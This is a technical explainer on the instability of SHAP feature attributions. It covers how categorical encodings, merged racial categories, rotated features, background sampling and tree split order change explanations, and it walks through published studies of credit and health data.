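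*On Marginal Feature Attributions of Tree-Based Models* calls it a "common misconception" that a categorical feature's marginal SHAP value is the sum of its columns' values. Amoukou and colleagues reach the same conclusion for conditional values and prove that treating the columns as a single player recovers the categorical feature's value. This also corrects the values of the other features, which summing leaves wrong.

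With marginal SHAP values, the sum over a category's columns is correct if the category does not interact with other features. The model is then one function of the category's columns plus another function of everything else. SHAP values are linear, so we can compute them for each function separately and add the results. The other features do not affect the first function, so all of its credit goes to the category's columns, and their sum is the same however that credit is split among them.

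This may explain why advice about Alibi looks contradictory. Seldon states in its documentation that summing the columns, grouping them, and including the encoding step in the model give the same results. *KernelShap redundant/incorrect API for OHE of the categorical features*, an issue in Alibi's GitHub repository, says that the sums do not converge to the true values and suggests removing the option. Seldon's tutorial uses logistic regression, which has no interactions on the log-odds scale, so the methods should nearly agree. A small gap can remain because the library averages probabilities before converting them to log-odds. This agreement would not extend to boosted trees, which usually contain interactions.

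Splitting a feature into several columns can change its total conditional value even when the model has no interactions. In the earlier example from Janzing and colleagues, where $f = x_1$, each feature gets a conditional value of 1/4. If $x_2$ becomes two identical columns, each of the three columns gets 1/6, so the total for $x_2$ rises to 1/3.

Amoukou and colleagues measured the difference for conditional values in a simulated model with three equally common categories and three numerical features whose coefficients depended on the category. For one example row, the category's summed value had a different sign under one-hot encoding than under dummy encoding, which omits one column. Across 1,000 new rows, the attributions almost always differed greatly from the correct ones, and dummy encoding did worse. Exact conditional values do not use impossible rows, so the differences came entirely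 from the change in the number of players. The test was severe because the coefficients changed sign between categories.

The effect was smaller on real data. The researchers trained a random forest on four categorical features of the Adult data: marital status, type of employer, race and education. Among 5,000 people, treating each feature's columns as one player instead of summing their attributions changed the ranking in 10 percent of cases. In the global comparison, education was important when its columns' attributions were summed but unimportant when the columns formed one player. The researchers note that the rate could be higher or lower on other data.

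Summing persists partly because of software limitations. According to the GitHub issue, KernelSHAP can group columns or include the encoding step in the model, but TreeSHAP can do neither. Summing is therefore the easy option for tree ensembles, the models in which interactions are most likely.

Separate columns also make conditional values slower to compute. Three features with four categories each have 8 possible feature sets, but their 12 one-hot columns have 4,096. *Explaining predictive models with mixed features using Shapley values* (2020) compares estimators that need one-hot columns with one based on conditional inference trees, which handles categories directly. The fastest one-hot method took two to five times as long as the tree method, and the study left out the one-hot methods for more than four features because they required too much computation.

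### Ordinal and target encoding

Ordinal encoding replaces each category with a whole number, and target encoding replaces it with the average outcome for that category in the training data. Both keep the feature as one column and one player, so no row can have two categories or none, but they can change what the model learns.

Suppose people commute equally often by bus, car and bicycle, and the average outcome is 0 for bus, 10 for car and 0 for bicycle. A linear model trained on each encoding gives these attributions for someone who drives, if commuting is unrelated to the other features:

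| Encoding | Bus, car, bicycle | Attribution of commuting |
|---|---|---|
| One-hot, summed | three columns | +6.7 |
| Target | 0, 10, 0 | +6.7 |
| Ordinal, bus first | 1, 2, 3 | 0 |
| Ordinal, car first | 2, 1, 3 | +5 |

If the bus is numbered first, the best straight line through the three averages is flat, so the model ignores commuting. If the car is numbered first, the line slopes downwards and the model captures part of the effect. The SHAP attributions differ, but each is correct for its own model. A decision tree would depend less on the order, because two splits can isolate the car whatever its number.

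Target encoding gives bus and bicycle the same code here, so no model can separate them. A linear model of these averages loses nothing, but if the two groups responded differently to another feature, no model could capture that difference.

Zhu, Qiu and Fu (2024), in *Comparative Study on the Performance of Categorical Variable Encoders*, tested 14 encodings with eight types of model on 28 datasets. They prove that models which begin by taking weighted sums of their inputs, such as standard neural networks, can learn weights that reproduce any other encoding from one-hot columns. In the commuting example, weights of 1, 2 and 3 on the three columns reproduce the first ordinal code. For tree-based models, they recommend target encoding and its variants.

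Some encodings make almost no difference to a trained model. *A Comparison of Modeling Preprocessing Techniques* (2023) compares one-hot encoding with Helmert coding, which represents three categories with two columns instead of three. Tree-based models made identical predictions with either encoding and gave the encoded features the same importance. Both studies measured the models rather than their SHAP values, so they show when the choice of encoding affects training but not how much it changes attributions.

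### Merging racial categories

In the second part of their 2025 study, Hwang and colleagues tested what happens when an analyst merges categories of race. The census data list eight races, which the researchers reduced to White, Black, Asian and Other for their baseline. They then tried merging three of the four groups, merging all four into two pairs, and merging only two. In every case, they calculated race's attribution by summing the attributions of its one-hot columns.

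A small example shows why merging can reduce the importance of race. Suppose 60 percent of applicants are White, 20 percent are Black and 20 percent belong to other groups. A credit model adds 10 points for White applicants, and race is unrelated to the other features. The average contribution is 6 points, so race gets +4 for a White applicant and −6 for anyone else. If the analyst merges White and Black applicants and retrains, the merged group gets its average, 7.5 points:

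| Applicant | Race before merging | Race after merging |
|---|---|---|
| White | +4 | +1.5 |
| Black | −6 | +1.5 |
| Other | −6 | −6 |

The global importance of race falls from 4.8 to 2.4, and its attribution for Black applicants changes sign. The new attributions are correct, because the new model treats Black and White applicants alike. If race were related to income or postcode, the model could use those features to recover part of the lost distinction, and SHAP would attribute that part to them instead of to race.

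In the first set of experiments, Hwang and colleagues kept one race separate, merged the others and trained a new model on the income data. The average importance of race fell in every version. When White was the separate group, the average fell only slightly, but race was the leading feature for far fewer people. When Asian was the separate group, both measures fell considerably.

Race still ranked first for only a few people in the Asian version, and its average attribution among them was higher than in the baseline. Hwang and colleagues conclude that these people are more likely to face discrimination. But the two averages cover different groups of people, so if race still ranks first only where its attribution is large, the average can rise even when nobody's attribution has increased.

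The second set of experiments tested whether a lender could hide its reliance on race from an auditor by merging racial categories. It also used the public health insurance dataset, which covers 25,524 people. Putting White and Black people in one category moved race well down the ranking in both datasets and brought its importance close to zero in the insurance data. The researchers suspect that being White was a strong signal by itself and that merging diluted it. For at least 98 percent of people, the attributions after merging still added up to the predicted class.

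The paper is unclear about whether the model changed in these experiments. Its description of the set-up says that the attack kept the original model fixed and altered only the inputs to the explainer, but its formal definition of the attack says that the model is always trained on the transformed feature. A fixed model would also need a rule for converting "White or Black" back into the original columns, and the paper does not give one for race.

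If the model was frozen, the lender would still use the original race categories to make decisions, and the explanation would describe inputs that the deployed model never receives. If the lender retrained the model, the low attribution would correctly show that the model no longer separates White from Black applicants directly, but its decisions could still be nearly the same as before, as they were when Frye and colleagues trained a network to ignore the sex field. The attributions alone can't distinguish these cases, so an auditor would need to see the original categories and compare decisions across them.

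### Rotated coordinates

An analyst can also keep the number of players the same but replace the features with combinations of them, such as the sum and difference in the previous section. This can move all the credit to one player. In the model $f = x_1 + x_2$, with both features averaging 0, a row with $x_1 = 2$ and $x_2 = 1$ has marginal values of 2 and 1. If the features are replaced with the sum $s = x_1 + x_2$ and the difference $d = x_1 - x_2$, the model becomes $f = s$, so $s$ gets 3 and $d$ gets 0.

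Conditional values change too. If $x_1$ and $x_2$ are Gaussian with variance 1 and a correlation of 0.9, their conditional values are 2.45 and 0.55. Their sum and difference are independent, so the conditional values of the sum and difference are again 3 and 0.

The invariance theorem of Amoukou and colleagues allows a player to consist of several numbers, but it does not cover recodings that mix players. If $x_1$ and $x_2$ together form one player, replacing them with $s$ and $d$ leaves that player's value at 3.

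Principal component analysis is the most common rotation of this kind. It replaces correlated features with uncorrelated weighted sums, ordered by how much of the data's variance each one captures. For two features with variance 1 and correlation $r > 0$, the first component is $(x_1+x_2)/\sqrt2$, with variance $1+r$, and the second is $(x_1-x_2)/\sqrt2$, with variance $1-r$. If the model is $b_1x_1 + b_2x_2$ and both averages are 0, their marginal values are

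$$\phi_{\text{first}} = \frac{(b_1+b_2)(x_1+x_2)}{2}, \qquad \phi_{\text{second}} = \frac{(b_1-b_2)(x_1-x_2)}{2}.$$

This rotation hides much of the disagreement between retrained models. Take the earlier models $f = x_1$ and $g = x_2$, and a row in which the features are 2 and 1.5:

| Model | $x_1$ | $x_2$ | First component | Second component |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $f = x_1$ | 2 | 0 | 1.75 | 0.25 |
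| $g = x_2$ | 0 | 1.5 | 1.75 | −0.25 |

The two models have completely different attributions for the original features but the same attribution for the first component, which ranks first in both. Their attributions differ only for the second component, which is small whenever the features have similar values.

However, a rejected applicant needs reasons such as debt or income, and a component mixes the two. In a linear model, the analyst can divide each component's attribution among the original features according to the features' weights in that component. For $f$, the first component then contributes 1 to $x_1$ and 0.75 to $x_2$, and the second contributes 1 and −0.75. The totals are 2 and 0, so the attributions for $f$ and $g$ again differ as much as they did on the original features.

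For nonlinear models, there is no single way to divide a combined feature's credit among the original columns. Let $f = (x_1+x_2)^3$, and compare the row (2, 1) with a reference row of zeros. If the sum is treated as one feature, it gets all 27 points. Sundararajan and Najmi list a property called proportionality, under which features that enter a model only through their sum share credit in proportion to their values. Under this property, $x_1$ would get 18 points and $x_2$ would get 9. Shapley values calculated directly for the two columns are 17 and 10.

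The components can be unstable. If two features are uncorrelated and have the same variance, every pair of perpendicular directions captures the variance equally well, so chance differences in the sample determine which pair the analysis returns. In the previous section's example, such a change of directions turned attributions of 2 and 0 into 1 and 1. Rotation therefore helps most when features are strongly correlated. The components also depend on the features' units, so analysts usually standardize them first.

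Other methods choose directions by their relevance to the model's predictions. *Disentangled Explanations of Neural Network Predictions by Finding Relevant Subspaces* (2022) attributes predictions to relevant subspaces, which are sets of directions, instead of to single inputs. Because these directions depend on the network, retraining it can change the subspaces as well as their attributions.

### Time series, images and text

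Time series, images and text have no natural list of players. *groupShapley* (2021), which computes Shapley values for groups of features, proposes dividing a time series into chunks because the value of a single time point may be of little interest. The length of the chunks can affect the result. Suppose a hospital alarm goes off if a patient's pulse is high for ten minutes in a row and the patient is at rest, and the comparison is with an active patient whose pulse is normal throughout. If the ten minutes form one chunk, pulse and rest each get 1/2 of the attribution. With one-minute chunks, pulse gets 10/11 in total. If the alarm instead needs just one high minute and a patient at rest, pulse gets 1/11 in total with one-minute chunks.

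The same arithmetic applies to images. Suppose a classifier recognizes a dog only when both the head and the tail are visible, and SHAP removes a region by replacing it with a blank patch. If the head and tail are each treated as one region, they get equal credit. If the analyst divides the head into four patches and the classifier needs all of them, the head's share rises to 4/5. In text, the division often depends on the language model's tokenizer, which splits some words into several tokens and leaves others whole. If a prediction requires two words together, one a single token and the other three tokens that are all necessary, the three-token word gets 3/4 of the credit.

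## How much SHAP varies when the model does not change

A lender can run SHAP twice on the same model, applicant and columns and get two different lists of reasons, because the explainer uses random sampling. Path-dependent TreeSHAP returns the same numbers on every run, but they depend on the order of the splits in each tree as well as on what the model predicts. Repeating the explanation does not reveal this dependence.

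### Random rows and random feature sets

KernelSHAP can draw both its background rows and its feature sets at random. In a linear model, the effect of the rows is easy to calculate. The attribution of feature $i$ is $\beta_i(x_i - \bar b_i)$, where $\bar b_i$ is the feature's average over the background rows. If an analyst draws $K$ rows from a large dataset, the attribution varies from one draw to the next with a standard deviation of

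$$\frac{|\beta_i|\,\sigma_i}{\sqrt{K}},$$

where $\sigma_i$ is the standard deviation of the feature in the data.

Suppose debt and income are independent, and $|\beta_i|\sigma_i$ is 10 points for both. With the full data as background, one applicant's debt contributes 6 points and her income 5. With a background of 100 random rows, each attribution has a standard deviation of 1 point, and income ranks above debt in 24 percent of runs. Two runs rank the features differently 36 percent of the time. With 1,600 rows, the rankings differ in about one pair of runs in 200.

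Sampling feature sets adds noise only if the features interact. Without interactions, $v(S)$ is a baseline plus a fixed amount for each known feature, so KernelSHAP's regression fits perfectly and gives the same coefficients for any adequate sample of sets. Interactions leave residuals, so the coefficients vary slightly from sample to sample. The noise disappears when the algorithm evaluates every set. By default, the SHAP library evaluates 2,048 sets plus two per feature, which is enough to cover every set for up to 11 features.

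An analyst can estimate this second kind of noise without repeating the explanation. Aanes (2026) introduces a bootstrap method that calculates standard deviations for KernelSHAP's attributions. In two simulation studies, it performed as well as or better than an existing bootstrap method. However, resampling the feature sets cannot measure the error from the background data, because every resample uses the same background rows.

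### Five runs of the same explanation

In *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, Hwang and colleagues measured the combined effect on four datasets. They trained decision trees, random forests, XGBoost models, standard neural networks, and FT-Transformers, which apply the attention mechanism of language models to tabular data. They counted each categorical feature as one player, so one-hot columns did not affect the results.

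With the model fixed, they explained every test row five times, each time with a new draw of 100 background rows, and compared all ten pairs of runs. They chose 100 because SHAP's tutorials commonly use it. These are the results for KernelSHAP and the FT-Transformer:

| Dataset | Rows | Features | Top feature differs, share of run pairs | Top feature changes at least once in five runs | Top three differ, share of run pairs |
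|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| German Credit | 988 | 16 | 4.4% | 8.1% | 28% |
| Diabetes | 392 | 8 | 5.9% | 11.4% | 30% |
| ACS Income | 45,960 | 8 | not reported | not reported | 24% |
| Give Me Some Credit | 45,000 | 10 | 42.9% | 67.7% | 49% |

The last dataset stands out; its task is to predict which borrowers will fall seriously behind on payments within two years. For two thirds of the 9,000 test borrowers, the leading reason changed at least once in five runs. Among those borrowers, it differed in an average of 63 percent of run pairs. That figure would be 40 percent if one run differed from four that matched, and 60 percent if the runs split three to two, so the runs were close to evenly divided for a typical affected borrower.

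The attributions themselves changed very little. Hwang and colleagues also measured the vector distance between two explanations (the square root of the summed squared differences between their attributions). For Give Me Some Credit, explanations that used 100 random rows were on average only 0.006 to 0.010 from those that used the full training data, depending on the model, which is at most one percentage point of predicted risk.

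The two results can both hold if the attributions are small. Only 6.7 percent of the borrowers in this dataset default. If the model puts someone's risk at 5 percent, the attributions have to account for a difference of less than two percentage points from that average, and a change of half a point may put another feature first. Hwang and colleagues also suggest that small gaps between features explain the reordering, though they did not measure the gaps within individual explanations.

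The 42.9 percent figure covers all test borrowers, most of whom are probably low risks that a lender would accept. Lenders' legal duty to give reasons concerns the applicants they turn down, and the rate among them could be higher or lower. Hwang and colleagues found that confident predictions on this dataset could be less stable than uncertain ones, but their confident group includes everyone with a predicted risk below 10 percent, so this finding does not settle the question for rejected applicants.

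The explanation of a confident refusal can also be unstable. The model gave Alice, the applicant from the first section whose two explanations had no top-three reason in common, a 94 percent probability of being a bad risk. Over five runs, her credit amount contributed between 1.8 and 8.8 percentage points and ranked from first to sixth. Her existing credits contributed between 0.4 and 8.4 points and ranked from second to eleventh. Alice is an extreme case because none of her features ranked in the top three in four or more of the five runs, whereas the median applicant in the German data had three features that did.

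### What the explainer seed controls

The explainer seed determined which background rows were used, but not which feature sets KernelSHAP sampled. KernelSHAP's own seed setting had no effect when it had to sample sets, so Hwang and colleagues do not attribute all the variation to the background.

This reservation matters mainly for German Credit. Its 16 features form 65,536 sets, of which KernelSHAP evaluated at most 1,024. The other three datasets have ten features or fewer, so KernelSHAP could evaluate every set, and only the background rows varied randomly. The 42.9 percent on Give Me Some Credit therefore appears to come only from the choice of 100 background rows.

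Runs with the whole training set as background support this reading. Disagreement fell to practically zero on Diabetes, but on German Credit the top three features still differed in about 9 to 13 percent of run pairs for the two kinds of neural network. Because the background was the same in each of these runs, the remaining disagreement probably comes from the sampled feature sets. Patel's much lower noise floor for age seems to reflect only this feature-set sampling.

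On Give Me Some Credit, increasing the background from 100 rows to 1,600 reduced the share of run pairs with different top-three features from 49 to 19 percent. Choosing the 100 rows more carefully helped less. Compress Then Explain, a method that selects rows that together resemble the full dataset, reduced disagreement about the top feature from 42.9 to 32.0 percent. On German Credit and Diabetes, it produced slightly more disagreement than choosing rows at random.

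Conditional SHAP values also varied between runs, because the software estimated them by random sampling. On Diabetes, the FT-Transformer's top feature differed in 5.2 percent of run pairs for conditional values and 7.1 percent for marginal ones. The two estimators used different amounts of data and sampling, so the gap may not be due to conditioning.

SHAP explanations can vary more between runs when a dataset has many features. Hwang and colleagues limited each KernelSHAP explanation to ten features in a heart-rhythm dataset with 278. Two runs typically shared only about five of the ten, and their top three differed in roughly 80 percent of comparisons.

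### How much disagreement is a lot

A Jaccard distance of 0.5 or a vector distance of 0.01 is hard to judge without a baseline. Hwang and colleagues therefore built null models, which generate artificial explanations that differ randomly by a chosen amount.

For vector distances, the null model divides a total of $T = 0.4$ among the $d$ features. On average, a leading group of $r$ features receives a share $\rho$ of it, and a parameter $\kappa$ determines how closely each draw follows that average. The expected squared distance between two draws is

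$$\frac{2T^2}{\kappa+1}\Bigl(1-\sum_{j=1}^{d} m_j^2\Bigr),$$

where $m_j$ is feature $j$'s average share of the total: $\rho/r$ for each feature in the leading group and $(1-\rho)/(d-r)$ for each of the others.

For ten features, with $r = 3$, $\rho = 0.7$ and $\kappa = 10$, the square root of this is 0.155. Hwang and colleagues tried a range of values for $\rho$ and $\kappa$ and used the lowest result as their threshold, which for ten features is 0.125.

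For KernelSHAP with 100 background rows, almost no pair of runs exceeded the threshold on any dataset. This is weak evidence of stability, because the threshold corresponds to 12.5 percentage points. If a borrower's attributions total only two or three points, two runs could differ on every feature and stay far below it. The researchers describe the fixed total as a common scale that does not match each prediction's own total.

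Rankings have a different null model, named after the statistician Colin Mallows. It starts from a central ranking $\pi_0$ and gives every other ranking $\pi$ a probability proportional to

$$q^{\,d(\pi,\pi_0)},$$

where $d(\pi,\pi_0)$ is the number of feature pairs that the two rankings put in opposite orders. At $q = 0.4$, a ranking with one pair of neighbours swapped is 0.4 times as likely as the central one. The threshold is again the lowest average distance over a range of settings, here with $q$ between 0.3 and 0.5.

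This calibration makes no practical difference for the top three features. The threshold for German Credit is a Jaccard distance of 0.298, and replacing a single feature already gives 0.5, so every change in the top three exceeds it. The last column of the earlier table therefore shows how often the top three changed.

The researchers also chose $q$, $\rho$ and $\kappa$ to roughly match the SHAP values and the variation they had observed. A difference that exceeds a threshold is therefore not necessarily statistically significant, and they present the null models as points of comparison rather than tests.

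### Model seeds and explainer seeds

To compare the explainer's noise with the effect of retraining, Hwang and colleagues also trained each model with five seeds while keeping the explainer's setting fixed. On German Credit and Diabetes, the model seed generally caused more disagreement than the explainer seed, though not for every model. On ACS Income and Give Me Some Credit, the explainer seed caused more.

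The size of the background may explain part of this pattern. Training usually becomes more stable as the dataset grows, but the noise from using 100 random background rows stays about the same whether they come from 300 rows or 36,000. An explainer with 1,600 background rows would be less noisy, and the model seed might then matter more on the large datasets.

Changing only the model seed probably also understates the effect of retraining in practice, because all five models used the same training data, while a bank that retrains each year also has new rows. For some tree models, such as XGBoost without row or column sampling, changing the seed may not change the model. On German Credit, the uncontrolled feature sets may have added noise to both sides of the comparison.

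### A K-means background is repeatable but different

Summarizing the background data with K-means greatly reduces the variation in SHAP values between runs, because the algorithm tends to find similar clusters each time. But the model's average prediction over the cluster centers can differ from its average over the original rows.

Suppose a tree predicts a 40 percent risk for borrowers whose debt exceeds half their income and 5 percent for everyone else. One cluster contains eight people with a debt ratio of 0.3 and two with a ratio of 0.9. Their average predicted risk is 0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × 40 = 12 percent. The summary replaces them with their mean ratio, 0.42, rounded to the nearest observed value, 0.3, which gives a risk of 5 percent. If this cluster is the whole background, a debt ratio of 0.9 contributes 28 percentage points to a borrower's predicted risk when SHAP uses the ten people,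 and 35 on every run when it uses the summary.

Hwang and colleagues used the Give Me Some Credit dataset to compare explanations from each kind of background with those from the full training data. The average vector distance was 0.026 to 0.051 for K-means, three to eight times as large as for random rows. The top three features differed from those of the full-data explanation in 78 to 90 percent of comparisons, depending on the model.

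The decision tree gives the cleanest comparison. Its top three features differed from the full-data result in 89 percent of cases with K-means, 16 percent with Compress Then Explain and 6 percent with random rows. For some of the neural networks, the sampled and full-data explanations added up to different predictions for the same person, so the choice of background data does not account for all of the distance between them.

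Hwang and colleagues call this a difference in what SHAP estimates, rather than an error. An explanation with a K-means background correctly compares the borrower with 100 artificial people. If the analyst wanted a comparison with the actual population, averaging more runs with random backgrounds would bring the result closer to it, but averaging more K-means runs would leave the same discrepancy. The K-means background also does not fully determine the comparison, because in this study KernelSHAP weighted each artificial person by the size of the cluster, while PermutationSHAP, which samples orders of the features, weighted them all equally.

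### Two trees that make the same predictions

Path-dependent TreeSHAP has no sampling noise because it uses the shares of training rows recorded in the tree. However, it can give different attributions to two models that have the same output for every input, as *On Marginal Feature Attributions of Tree-Based Models* shows with an example. Marginal and conditional SHAP values give such models the same attributions, a property called *implementation invariance*.

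The example has two features, and the model's output depends only on whether each is positive or negative:

| | $x_1$ negative | $x_1$ positive |
|---|---|---|
| $x_2$ positive | output 1 (27% of rows) | output 2 (39%) |
| $x_2$ negative | output 2.03 (33%) | output 2.03 (1%) |

Tree A splits on $x_2$ first and then, if $x_2$ is positive, on $x_1$. Tree B splits on $x_1$ first and on $x_2$ in both branches. They compute the same function. For a row with negative $x_1$ and positive $x_2$, the prediction is 1 and the average is 1.74, so the attributions must add up to −0.74:

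| Method | Output if only $x_1$ is known | Output if only $x_2$ is known | $x_1$ | $x_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Path-dependent, tree A | 1.35 | 1.59 | −0.490 | −0.250 |
| Path-dependent, tree B | 1.57 | 1.40 | −0.287 | −0.453 |
| Marginal, either tree | 1.35 | 1.40 | −0.395 | −0.345 |
| Conditional, either tree | 1.57 | 1.59 | −0.382 | −0.358 |

The conditional row assumes that only the signs of the features carry information about each other.

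In tree A, if only $x_2$ is known, the algorithm follows the branch for positive values and averages over the rows that reached it, which gives the conditional expectation: (0.27 × 1 + 0.39 × 2)/0.66 = 1.59. If only $x_1$ is known, the algorithm averages over both branches at the top, weighted by their shares of all rows, which gives the marginal expectation: 0.34 × 2.03 + 0.66 × 1 = 1.35. Tree B reverses the roles of the two features. Path-dependent TreeSHAP thus uses the conditional expectation for the feature at the top and the marginal expectation for the other, so the ranking depends on which feature the tree splits on first.

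A training algorithm could easily produce either tree. Regression tree algorithms commonly choose the split that leaves the least variance within the branches, and here the first split leaves a variance of 0.160 in tree A and 0.158 in tree B. A slightly different training sample could reverse the choice, which would change the ranking for 27 percent of the data without changing any prediction. More training data would not remove the difference between the two sets of attributions, because the shares of rows would converge to the values in the example.

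The discrepancy requires dependent features, because the path-dependent game equals the marginal one when features are independent. In an ensemble, the attributions are sums over many trees, so the effects of different split orders may partly cancel. The example shows that the ranking can reverse, but its numbers were chosen to produce a reversal, so it cannot be used to estimate how often reversals happen in real ensembles.

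SHAP's approximate option for tree explanations is even more sensitive. It considers only the order in which the features appear in the tree and credits each feature with the change in the average output at its split. In tree A, $x_1$ gets −0.591 and $x_2$ gets −0.149. In tree B, $x_1$ gets −0.174 and $x_2$ gets −0.567. SHAP's documentation warns that this option puts too much weight on lower splits.

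### What the software does by default

Since version 0.47, released in March 2025, the SHAP library's default setting for tree models has been "auto", which uses the path-dependent algorithm without background data and the interventional algorithm with it. Adding a background dataset therefore changes the algorithm as well as the baseline. Explaining probabilities instead of log-odds works only with the interventional algorithm.

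The notes for SHAP's 0.53.0 release candidate list no change to this default. Another Python library, shapiq, uses path-dependent mode for trees by default.

SHAP's default handling of background data can hide sampling noise. For tabular data, the component that fills in unknown features keeps at most 100 background rows unless the user raises the limit. If a user supplies 36,000 rows, it samples 100 of them using a random seed that defaults to 0, so every rerun uses the same 100 rows and repeats the same sampling error.

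Upgrading the library can change which background rows are sampled, even if the seed stays the same. Version 0.42 switched from sampling with replacement to sampling without it, and the documentation warns that results may not be reproducible across that change. Since version 0.52.0, released in May 2026, the library has logged a message whenever it reduces the background (SHAP, *Release notes*, 2026). Many users will not see this message because it is logged at the "INFO" level, which Python does not display by default. To find out how much the choice of rows matters, users have to draw several backgrounds themselves, each with a different seed.

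## Whether the instability comes from the data, the model or the method

Unstable attributions have three possible sources. The data may not determine how to divide credit among correlated features, training may produce one of many good models by chance, and SHAP may add variation of its own. All three can occur at once, so an experimenter has to change one thing at a time to separate them.

The clearest evidence that instability comes from the data is the earlier example of two columns that are exact copies, where even a larger dataset can't favour one over the other. Without exact copies, the evidence is that instability changes with the data while the learner and the explainer stay the same. *The Attribution Impossibility* reports simulations with two groups of five features correlated at 0.8. Flip rates were above 10 percent for 7 of the 20 pairs within the groups when both outcomes were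 equally common, and for all 20 when one outcome was five times as common as the other. A rare outcome gives the learner fewer examples from which to tell similar features apart.

The two-seed design described earlier separates the other two sources. Changing only the training seed shows how much attributions vary because of training, and changing only the explainer seed shows how much they vary because of SHAP. As Hwang and colleagues note, Shapley values are unique for a given model, input and value function, so any variation with these fixed must come from estimating the values. Running other attribution methods on the same set of models can also show whether SHAP is unusually unstable.

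### When the comparison population changes

Some changes in attributions correctly reflect a change in the data. In a linear model, the marginal SHAP value of a feature is $b_i(x_i - \mu_i)$, the fitted coefficient times the feature's value minus its background average. Aas and colleagues proved this formula for independent features, and Chen and colleagues point out that for marginal values it also holds when the features are correlated.

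Suppose a lender's risk score rises by 0.4 points for every thousand dollars of debt and by 1.5 points for every missed payment. An applicant owes 30,000 dollars and has missed three payments. If the average applicant owes 20,000 dollars and has missed one, debt contributes 4 points and missed payments contribute 3. Two years later the average debt has risen to 26,000 dollars, and the lender updates the background data but keeps the model. The same applicant now gets 1.6 points for debt and 3 for missed payments, so missed payments have replaced debt as the main reason for her high score, even though the score is the same.

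Each explanation is correct for its own population. The attribution changes by the coefficient times the change in the average, so a small shift in the population has a small effect. This is consistent with the view in *RelShap* (2026) that using the training data or the full dataset as background makes little difference when their distributions match. *RelShap* contrasts this with earlier work in which a skewed or deliberately manipulated background substantially distorted SHAP explanations.

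*VARSHAP* (2025), which proposes a more local attribution method, treats this dependence on the population as a flaw. Its test uses two datasets that differ in how the outcome depends on the features for one group of rows, far from the point being explained. SHAP's attributions for that point differed considerably between the datasets. The difference remained when the researchers replaced the trained neural networks with the true formulas, which rules out training as the cause.

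Whether this is a flaw depends on what the user wants to know. A change in a distant group can alter the average prediction, which SHAP uses as its baseline, so the resulting difference in attributions is not noise. But someone who wants to know how the model responds to small changes around one applicant needs a different method.

### Why "true importance" has several meanings

Researchers often test an attribution method by comparing its ranking with the features' true importance. Even in a model with two features, reasonable definitions of importance can disagree. Let

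$$x_1 = z + \eta, \qquad x_2 = \eta,$$

where $z$ is the signal to predict and $\eta$ is unrelated noise. On its own, $x_2$ tells us nothing about $z$. But $x_1 - x_2$ equals $z$ exactly, so the best model gives $x_2$ a coefficient of −1. Statisticians call such a feature a suppressor, because it removes noise from another feature.

If the signal and the noise are independent, each with variance 1, and $x_1$ is a measurement of the signal, four questions about importance have these answers:

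| Question | $x_1$ | $x_2$ |
|---|---|---|
| What is its coefficient in the best model? | 1 | −1 |
| How much of the signal's variance can it explain alone? | 50% | 0% |
| How much explained variance would a retrained model lose without it? | 100% | 50% |
| How much would changing it in the world change the signal? | 0 | 0 |

For a row with $z = 1$ and $\eta = 2$, the features are 3 and 2 and the prediction is 1. The marginal SHAP values are 3 and −2. If the signal and noise are Gaussian, the conditional SHAP values are 1.25 and −0.25. The conditional value for $x_2$ is the average of its effects on the expected prediction when it is added before and after $x_1$. Adding it first changes nothing, and adding it second lowers the expected prediction from 1.5 to 1, so the average is −0.25.

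Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, derived formulas for a two-class version of this example. Both kinds of SHAP value credit the suppressor, as do LIME, permutation importance (the loss of accuracy after shuffling a feature's values), partial dependence plots (which show the average prediction as one feature varies) and several other methods. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (2024) describes this as a general problem with popular attribution methods.

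The criticism relies on a definition of importance that requires a feature to be statistically associated with the target. That definition suits a scientist looking for disease markers, but for someone checking what the model does, an explanation of $x_1 - x_2$ that gave $x_2$ no credit would be wrong.

Wilming and colleagues also warn that a suppressor's weight can be more than twice that of the informative feature. This is less of a danger when reading SHAP values than when reading the weights directly, because a marginal SHAP value also depends on how much the feature varies. In their example, the root mean square of the marginal SHAP values is always smaller for the suppressor than for the informative feature.

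*cc-Shapley* (Martin and Haufe, 2026) uses a medical example to show how easily people can misread a suppressor. A patient eats breakfast before a blood glucose test for diabetes. In the simulated data, each gram of carbohydrate raises the reading by 0.4 units, diabetes raises it by 40, and 15 percent of patients have diabetes. Under the paper's formula, a reading of 129 means a 96 percent chance of diabetes after a breakfast with 30 grams of carbohydrate, 15 percent after 60 grams and 0.1 percent after 90 grams. A good model therefore needs breakfast size as an input, and a large breakfast gets a negative conditional Shapley value. A reader who took this value as a statement about health would conclude that a large breakfast protects against diabetes.

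Martin and Haufe argue that data alone can't prevent this mistake. Their variant of the Shapley value uses a causal diagram and treats the other known features as if someone had set them by hand. Setting the glucose level by hand would break its link with both breakfast and diabetes, so breakfast gets no credit. They reject the simpler remedy of judging each feature alone because it misses features that are informative only in combination. For example, if two independent features are each −1 or 1 with equal probability and the outcome is their product, neither feature alone helps predict the outcome, but together they determine it.

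### The Bank Underground simulation

The choice of definition affects how to interpret a simulation by Cickovic and Serafino (2026), in *Explainability in machine learning*, a post on Bank Underground, the Bank of England's staff blog. They generated two datasets, each with 50,000 rows and 50 features. The features were independent in one dataset and correlated in the other, with a median absolute correlation of about 0.20 and much stronger correlations between a few pairs. In both, the outcome was a weighted sum of the features plus noise.

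They fitted a linear regression, a random forest, a gradient-boosted model and a neural network to each dataset, and ranked the features with SHAP, LIME, partial dependence plots and permutation importance. They then compared each ranking with the order of the weights that generated the data, and repeated the procedure 500 times. The published results cover the top ten features.

With independent features, the Spearman correlation between the two rankings stayed close to 1. With correlated features, the medians typically fell to between 0.3 and 0.8, and some runs gave negative values. Moving the top feature in a ranking of ten to sixth place would lower the Spearman correlation from 1 to 0.82. Cickovic and Serafino conclude that even modest correlation between features makes it harder to identify which ones drive a model's behaviour.

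However, their score compares the ranking with the weights that generated the data, not with the behaviour of the model trained on that data. The ranking can differ from the weights because the fitted model differs from them or because the method explains the model poorly, and the score doesn't separate these causes.

Linear regression helps to separate them. By the formula above, the mean absolute marginal SHAP value is

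$$I_i = |b_i| \cdot E|x_i - \mu_i|,$$

whatever the correlations. If all features have the same spread, SHAP therefore ranks them exactly by the size of their fitted coefficients. Hooker and Mentch (2019), in *Please Stop Permuting Features*, proved similar results for two of the other methods. For a linear model, the expected permutation importance is proportional to the squared coefficient times the feature's variance, and the slope of the partial dependence plot is the coefficient itself. LIME also approximately recovers a linear model's coefficients under suitable sampling.

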